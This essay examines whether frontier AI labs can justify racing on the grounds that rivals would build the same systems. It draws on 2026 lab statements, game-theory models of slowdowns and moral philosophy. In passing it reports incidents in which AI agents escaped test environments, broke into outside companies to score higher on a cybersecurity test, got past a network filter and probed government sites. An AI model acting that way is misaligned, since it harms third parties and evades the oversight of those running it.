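# Whether frontier AI labs have standing to argue that racing is unavoidable

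## The argument that AI labs must race

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The four biggest, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Meta and Chinese developers compete with them. Many of the Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described those models in July as closing the gap.

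The heads of frontier AI labs say publicly that their technology could do catastrophic harm, yet they keep building it. One common defence is the race argument, which holds that a lab may, or should, keep building because others would build the same thing if it stopped. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, put a version of this argument to Elon Musk in a 2015 email, before OpenAI was founded.

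Racing here means developing AI faster than one thinks wise because rivals might otherwise get there first. A lab that works flat out but sees no danger in its speed is not racing in this sense. Some of the people who run the labs have come close to saying that they are racing. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, monitoring means checking whether it does, and scaling means training on ever more computing power.) OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

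Speed became a more urgent issue in 2026 for two reasons. AI systems began to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this process could advance faster than humans can understand the results. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

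### The premises

Speakers usually state the race argument in one sentence and leave the rest implicit. The full argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. If we stop, others will build the same thing about as soon.
2. Their building it would be no better than our building it, and might be worse.
3. So our stopping would do no good.
4. An act is permissible if leaving it undone would do no good.
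5. So we may build.

The opening premise appears almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The argument depends heavily on the words "nearly as fast". Believing that AI will arrive eventually, whoever builds it, is not enough to show that stopping would be useless, because a delay might be worth having. Amodei himself came to think so, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment.

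The next premise compares the lab with its rivals. If the rivals are merely as good as we are, the argument permits us to build, but if they are worse, building begins to look like a duty. Anthropic favours the second version. Amodei wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By November he was also describing the company's founding idea as a comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a lab that built carefully and set an example could make the total risk from AI lower than if that lab did not exist.

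Together, these two premises imply the no-difference claim in line 3, that the outcome would be the same, or worse, if the agent refrained. To conclude from this that "we may build", the labs also need the principle in line 4, which they leave unstated. That principle is the only line about morality in general rather than about AI and the companies that make it, so a critic can accept all the labs' forecasts about their rivals and still reject it.

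The argument as written is about stopping, but most of the dispute in 2026 was about speed. If "stop" is replaced with "slow down", the opening premise becomes that others will overtake the lab, and the lab stands to lose its place at the front. Pachocki makes this version of the argument in his essay. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", and immediately added that he did not mean that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. An argument that a lab may build AI at all does not settle whether it may build at the speed needed to stay first.

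The harm a lab suffers by falling behind is different from a lack of benefit to the world. Axios conflated the two when it compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would rather that both slowed than that both raced. Suppose each lab gets 3 points for racing while the other slows, 2 if both slow, 1 if both race and 0 for slowing alone. If both are racing and one slows, its own score falls from 1 to 0 and its rival's rises from 1 to 3. Its restraint does make a difference, but the rival gets the benefit. "We cannot afford to stop" may well be true in such a game, but it does not follow that stopping would do no good.

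To get from one to the other, the labs need to claim that a lab that drops back loses its influence over how the technology turns out. Pachocki says OpenAI sought so much computing power from about 2017 onwards because it believed it had no other way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). The lab's loss is then a loss to everyone, provided that the lab would have used its influence better than whoever replaces it. This repeats the earlier comparison of builders, and a lab that makes it is judging its own merits.

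"We" and "others" can also refer to either companies or countries. In January Amodei made the argument first about companies and then about countries. He said that if every company in the democracies slowed, by agreement or by decree, "then authoritarian countries would simply keep going". The two versions need different evidence. What a Chinese developer would do is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if Anthropic slowed, and a speaker who switches between the versions can answer a question about a domestic rival with a fact about China.

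### Four uses of one sentence

"If we don't build it, someone else will" can do at least four jobs, and speakers seldom say which one they have in mind.

The claim that AI labs must race can be a prediction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, who studies the national security risks of new technology, described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if it is possible to invent the technology, somebody eventually will. Amodei's remark in his January essay that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" is also a prediction, though made after the fact. Expecting something to happen doesn't by itself make it permissible, just as believing that someone will rob a house this year doesn't mean believing that anyone may rob it.

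As a justification, the claim that labs must race means that building is right, or at least permissible, given what rivals will do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this view, the lab is doing nothing wrong, and any other company in the same position with the same intentions may do the same.

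Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong, or at least not what a decent agent would do in decent circumstances, but denies deserving some or all of the blame. For example, a witness who lies in court because someone has threatened her children can admit that perjury is wrong and still deny that she deserves full blame. No frontier lab has explicitly offered the race as an excuse, because that would mean admitting wrongdoing. Anthropic comes closest when it grants in its constitution that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic could base an excuse on this concession, but it does not, and it adds that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

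Some of the company's staff spoke in similar terms in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, and *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes his verdict on Anthropic and OpenAI: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "Trying its best" is a plea in mitigation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company's existence makes the world safer. The same act cannot be both right and a wrong that we should forgive, so a lab that uses both defences should choose one.

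The last use of the sentence is as policy advice to a government. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, as Curi and colleagues report, "then nothing else matters". By "we" Bessent meant the United States, whose government could slow Anthropic and OpenAI together if it chose, and his reason did not involve rivalry between those two companies. He also did not treat the race with China as ruling out every kind of agreement. By 11 November he was saying that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also reported plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious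 AI incidents.

The argument can succeed in one of these uses and fail in another. The prediction may be right while the justification fails, if labs should hold back even when doing so would achieve nothing. Good policy advice may rest on facts about the labs' behaviour that the labs are not entitled to cite in their own defence. An excuse can succeed only if the justification fails, because a lab that was right to race has nothing to excuse.

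### From a reason to proceed to a reason for common rules

At the start of 2026, the race was mainly an argument for continuing to develop AI. Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In a small part of his essay, he did allow for a "slight moderation": democracies could deny China advanced chips, then use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully under common legal rules.

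The tone changed over the summer. On 4 June, Anthropic published a post arguing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

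The signatories wrote that each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Comments that some of them added in a personal capacity show how much the phrase "competitive pressure" can cover. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes a choice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

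Pachocki's essay followed on 6 September. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, and he warned that this must not "become an excuse for recklessness". He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he believed that "broader interventions are required".

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He divided the necessary steps into those that one company can take alone and those that need the whole industry or several governments. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's timeline. In the same period, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind,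 called the direction correct.

Within nine months, the same observation about rivals had led to a new conclusion. In January, the argument was that we should carry on because the others will not stop. By September, it was that someone must slow us all, because the others will not stop if only we do. The later argument depends on a distinction that the earlier one blurred, between unilateral restraint, where one lab slows and the rest carry on, and joint restraint, where all the leading labs slow under a common rule. The labs still say that unilateral restraint achieves little, but they now say that joint restraint would achieve a lot.

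Amodei's stated reasons for the change concern the danger of AI and the value of extra time, and have almost nothing to do with his rivals. He cites the faster progress since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. He also says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His position on China had changed only partly. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he says that the democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over their authoritarian rivals allows, and that a slowdown longer than that lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

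For now, the new conclusion leaves much of the old one in place. A lab that says only common rules can slow the race implies that it may continue at about its present speed until those rules arrive. Critics noticed this immediately. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. The Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, said more mildly that the leading AI companies could in theory slow their progress at any time. Altman conceded some of this, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. OpenAI had already paused some of its own model training after the Hugging Face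 break-in, so a lab can evidently stop for a while when it is alarmed enough.

### When "we" are among the "others"

Amodei says that others will build AI nearly as fast, but Anthropic is itself one of the others to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Its conduct can therefore help make the claim true when its rivals say it, whereas nothing a historian does can make it true that nobody could have kept AI from being built in the 2020s. Each of the four labs can point to the other three. If every lab would slow down once it was sure the rest would, then what each says about the rest is true only because none of them has that assurance yet, and each helps withhold it by carrying on.

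Some of Anthropic's influence on the race is visible. Amodei grants that leading the field "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Amodei's hope that a careful lab will pull its competitors towards better habits also depends on rivals responding to what Anthropic does. If they copy its safety practices, they probably respond to its speed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Amodei, who proposes to manage its pace, runs the company that is currently winning.

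China complicates this, because Berkowitz found no one there having a similar change of heart. Four American companies could all slow down and still face a rival that had promised them nothing. But competition with that rival justifies at most the speed needed to stay ahead of it. It does not explain why the four must also outrun one another. When a lab defends that part of the race by citing what "others" will do, those others are companies that cite the lab's conduct in return. A bystander can report this arrangement as a fact, but it is doubtful that a lab can offer it as a justification, because the lab's own next training run is part of it.

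## Is the race unavoidable, and for whom?

"Nobody can stop the AI race" can mean at least three things: that one lab cannot stop the race by slowing down alone, that the leading labs could not stop it even if they all slowed together, or that the labs and their governments could not stop it even by acting together. Each claim is stronger than the one before. Evidence for the first gives little support to the other two, because labs that cannot stop the race alone might still be able to stop it together, or with their governments.

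Most of what the labs have said about competitive pressure is about the situation of a single lab. Even if one lab could not end the race by dropping out, it might still make the race slower or less dangerous.

### When racing pays

Game theory helps show what "unavoidable" could mean. The table below shows the prisoner's dilemma with the same scores as before. Each cell gives lab A's score first, then lab B's.

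| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. If the labs were in a stag hunt, each lab would prefer slowing together to racing past a rival that had slowed. A lab might have that preference if it thought the winner of a reckless race would have a system it could not control.

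| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should slow if B slows (3 against 2) and race if B races (1 against 0). If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2*p* for slowing and 1 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

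In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each lab to see that the others have slowed, but in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the scores. A fine of 2 points for racing would cut the reward for racing alone from 3 to 1, and for racing together from 1 to −1. Each lab would then do better by slowing down, whatever its rival did. So a government may be able to end even a race that no lab has reason to leave.

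The labs' behaviour does not settle whether their situation rewards racing. Katja Grace, the lead author of a large survey of AI researchers, argues that people can race even when it doesn't. People might play chess with great determination when all the prizes are for draughts, because they have misjudged what wins. Grace's point matters because the labs use the race to justify imposing risks on other people, and sometimes to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments require that racing really is each lab's best move.

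### Three labs and a common rule

In November 2026 an economist at Texas A&M University tried to quantify the difference between restraint by one lab and restraint by all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

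Safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces the danger at every later stage. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the potential gains for all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

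Should a lab take one more month? Gan writes *V* for the amount by which an extra month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard of catastrophe. If a common rule binds all three labs, the prize goes to one of them at any speed, so as a group they should accept the month whenever

*V* ≥ *r*,

where *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, here 0.25%. A lab racing on its own account accepts the month only if

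*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the racing lab's threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the group's. Rivalry for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that, and another half point is there because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

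When the labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that serves the three labs best, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. That rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. Under a milder rule, which is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the probability is 47%.

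Gan then binds only one lab and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab is restrained | Chance if the limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A limit adopted by one lab alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what it achieves when it binds everyone. Gan rightly concludes that a single lab can do much less than a common rule. But by these figures, one lab's restraint still lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%. A lab that accepted them could not say that stopping would do no good.

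About 14 of those points come from removing most of the lab's own share of the danger. If both rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would have been about 61%. But by the model's formulas, the lab that slows arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred.

The model favours restraint by assuming that when a lab slows, neither its computing power nor its third of the danger passes to its rivals. The benefit would shrink if the lab's engineers and chips went to them. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. With the values Gan uses, a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged, but if the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

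In the model, the labs also have a fair reason to distrust promises among themselves, because if all three voluntarily adopted the slow pace, each would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore expects no effect on the pace of development from agreements such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. Besides a binding rule, complete and immediate publication of every capability finding would slow the labs to the joint pace in the model, because then no lab could get ahead. Real open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

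All these numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes how fast labs race, with a 50% research share, and works out how strong the rivalry must be to explain it. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, so the gap is 21 points rather than 69. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of rivalry can explain the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff.

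Gan admits other limits to the model. The labs cannot change speed along the way or choose how much to spend on safety, and customer revenue does not affect their decisions. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do, and safety research does not improve as total computing power grows. The model also has no Chinese lab, so its results bear on whether three domestic rivals could stop racing one another, but hardly at all on what would happen abroad if they did.

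### What one lab did alone

OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 provide some evidence about unilateral restraint. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

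Altman then talked with his staff about coordinating a wider, voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Another escape came first, on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and used it to get answers from an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but staff were unsure whether to pause and did not shut the run down by hand until two and a half hours later. This account comes from *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* by 罗 (2026), a reporter for The Beijing News. On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents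 probed US government sites*. Three days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI stopped both times without a law or a deal with its rivals, but the pauses are little evidence of what would happen if a lab stopped for a year. The September pause lasted eleven days and covered only internal development. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have had other uses for the chips it wasn't using for training.

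Each pause followed particular faults that engineers could try to fix. A lab that slowed because nobody knows how to align much more capable models would have no such obvious point to restart. It is also not clear that OpenAI's rivals were working at full speed while it paused. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic's own models escaped in outside tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

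By a rough estimate from Gan's formula for the prize, half a month's delay worsens a lab's odds against a rival by less than 4%, while a year's delay cuts them to two fifths of what they were. A lab may therefore be able to accept a pause as short as OpenAI's even in a real race.

### China and the idea of a finish line

If all the leading American labs slowed, Chinese developers could carry on. This is the best reason to doubt that the labs could end the race even by acting together, and it has grown stronger. In August 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) put China about a year behind on public benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI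 had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. OpenAI gave the general reason in its cybersecurity action plan from the spring, where it said it expects advanced capabilities to spread quickly as competitors adapt and techniques become known.

A three-month lead would not allow a pause of several years, but it might allow a joint slowdown of some weeks or months, which is longer than the one OpenAI took by itself. The gap may also be a poor guide to what Chinese labs would do if the leaders slowed. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Some of the followers' speed therefore depends on the leaders, and they might slow as well if they had less to copy. It is hard to know how much they would slow unless the leaders try it.

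*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Without something like this doctrine, the case for putting winning above almost everything else weakens. The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody rules the world today because their ancestors developed electricity first, and that all developed countries now have cars and computers regardless of who built them first. It says AI would be a true race if it could improve itself past some threshold almost overnight. But then the winner would have no time to fix a misaligned system before it became enormously powerful, which makes winning look much less attractive.

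The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fuller case against a national race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They grant much of what advocates of racing believe and model a country's prospects as a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the scores of two outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner would dominate |
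|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers include preventive war, the misuse of AI that obeys its owners, and AI that escapes control. Racing also leaves less time to deal with them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous model does little good in a country that has decided it cannot stop.

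Leading the race may not bring dominance, because it is hard to stay far ahead. A decisive advantage might require a very large lead, and a rival that can steal a model's weights, or sabotage the data centre where the model is trained, will rarely fall that far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a very fast takeoff could still create a large lead, but argue that it would also raise the risk that nobody controls the resulting AI.

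Even in the last column, racing never scores worse than holding back. Both score 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. The table alone therefore does not show that racing is against a country's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also needs their further claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. If racing were certain to make the rival race, it would score 1. Holding back would score more on average if it gave a better than one-in-three chance that the rival would hold back too. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does.

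The answer then depends on whether China is certain to race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to human-level AI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved between countries. That evidence is now old, but in October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Werner adds that Chinese leaders also hear American talk of permanent dominance, and that they would have every reason to speed up if they believed it. On this view, predicting that China will race can help cause the race.

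### When a moratorium would be in a state's interest

A moratorium might be in both countries' self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built if it raced, and no chance if it paused. The model measures the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

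Suppose two states are exactly level, the winner gains everything, and there is little doubt about the technology. The paper's formulas then imply that each state races whatever the other does if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does what the other does, as in the stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing would win.

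Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will probably put *C* well above 1.6. But governments act on their own estimates, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They think it is growing, and cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and government action on AI safety, though most of the action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. They also expect a moratorium to become harder with more than two players, and their model treats each state as a single rational agent that chooses only once.

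One of their cases fits the American worry about China fairly well. In it, the leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the country behind sees an opportunity and keeps going. Chinese suspicion is directed at the leader instead, since a pause that preserves the current order is not very attractive to whoever is second. 罗 accepted that OpenAI's incidents were real and its warnings sincere, but noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were the ones already ahead, and wanted rules that applied equally to everyone.

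### Checking and enforcing

Even if both governments wanted a slowdown, each would need to know whether the other was complying. Inspectors might find a giant data centre, but better algorithms are much harder to detect, and over time they reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly speeds up while the others comply improves its odds of winning, and a state would face the same temptation.

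Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which tells each side what the other is doing, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. Good verification might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only let each side watch the other defect. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to bind major powers. As a stopgap, they consider threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which they think might gain time but at some risk of nuclear escalation. But they also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

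These obstacles are serious and may defeat a long moratorium, but they do not show that one is impossible, because governments have barely tried. In late September 2026 President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. Condon reports that Trump later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". Trump was choosing not to slow down, and his reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that America has no time to spare, since a bigger lead lets a country slow down for longer without losing it.

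## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it?

Even if the labs are right that when one of them declines to build something, a rival will build it about as soon, the race argument needs another premise to show that building it is permissible. The unstated premise is that an act is permissible if leaving it undone would do no good. Philosophers have argued about that principle for half a century, often using weapons as their example.

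### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known case in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and few prospects. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the laboratory will carry on without George, and the job would go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with greater zeal.

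A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, will say George should take the job. His family gains, and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted this answer, and objected even more to how easily the utilitarian reaches it. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which act produces the most well-being, he no longer acts on commitments of his own, and he loses what Williams called his integrity.

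This objection has limits. George is also committed to his children, and if his refusal led to a weapon that killed millions, few of us would admire him for sticking to his principles.

George's position seems close to the one behind Anthropic's "calculated bet", but it differs in two ways. George keeps the zealot out by taking a job that already exists, whereas founding a new lab creates new jobs and leaves the zealot in his. George can also work slowly, while a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to do the zealot's work at about the zealot's speed.

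In the same essay, Williams describes Jim, a traveller who comes across a soldier about to kill twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen if Jim kills one. Many philosophers who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences still accept that Jim may do it. The political theorist James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, points out that many of them would object if Jim instead had to kill someone from a neighbouring village who was in no danger. So it matters to them that the victim would have died anyway.

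But the fact that someone else would do it doesn't matter enough to support the race argument's principle. Victor Tadros, another philosopher, changed the story so that the soldier means to kill only one villager, and will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim kills the villager instead. The villager is no worse off and Jim gets the jellybeans, but it is surely still wrong for Jim to kill him. Williams's version differs because killing one villager rescues nineteen others. Without a rescue, Jim may not kill the villager just because he would die anyway.

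One difference from Jim that favours the labs is that he intends the villager's death, because he gets nothing without it, while no lab needs a catastrophe to profit. An arms exporter likewise profits once the buyer pays, even if nobody ever fires the weapons. Christensen sketches an objection that applies even when the seller doesn't intend harm. A funeral director makes money from other people's misfortune by easing it, but someone who sells weapons to a brutal regime makes money by helping to cause the misfortune, and treats the victims' weakness as an opportunity. A lab that says only "others would do it" is open to this objection. A lab that says its work makes everyone safer is claiming to be more like Jim with the twenty villagers, and has to show that its work does make people safer.

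### Harms that many people do together

Jonathan Glover took up this argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People had used the argument to defend selling arms to apartheid South Africa. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one bowl, he would plainly harm somebody. So each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, although all the villagers go hungry.

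Glover answered that when it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who does one has caused a hundredth of it. This reasoning applies quite well to the speed of the AI race. If thirty model releases by several companies together shorten the time safety researchers have by a year, each company is responsible for its share of that lost year, even if nobody could tell what difference any one release made.

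The bandits excuse each theft as too small to matter, while the labs say that someone else would step in if they stopped. Dividing up the harm does not answer the labs' excuse if a rival would have taken exactly the same beans. Derek Parfit addressed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

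To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the leading American labs could prevent a catastrophe by slowing together, each of them is in that group, and none can defend itself by pointing to the others. If Chinese developers would also have to slow down, the group includes them too, but the American labs are still in it.

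Parfit also described a case in which someone may take part in a killing. A poisoner has given a man a drink that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. He does it because the man is already doomed, and would not have done it otherwise. Parfit thought the second person acts rightly, because the smallest group that could have prevented the death contains only the poisoner. A lab might say that it too builds only because its rivals have already put everyone in danger. That can be true only if the lab is willing to stop if its rivals do. A lab that would build regardless of what its rivals did is like one of the two people who fired.

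### What the arms seller has to know

Police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters in 2014. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen calls this defence the inconsequence argument and tries to answer it without assuming anything a consequentialist would reject.

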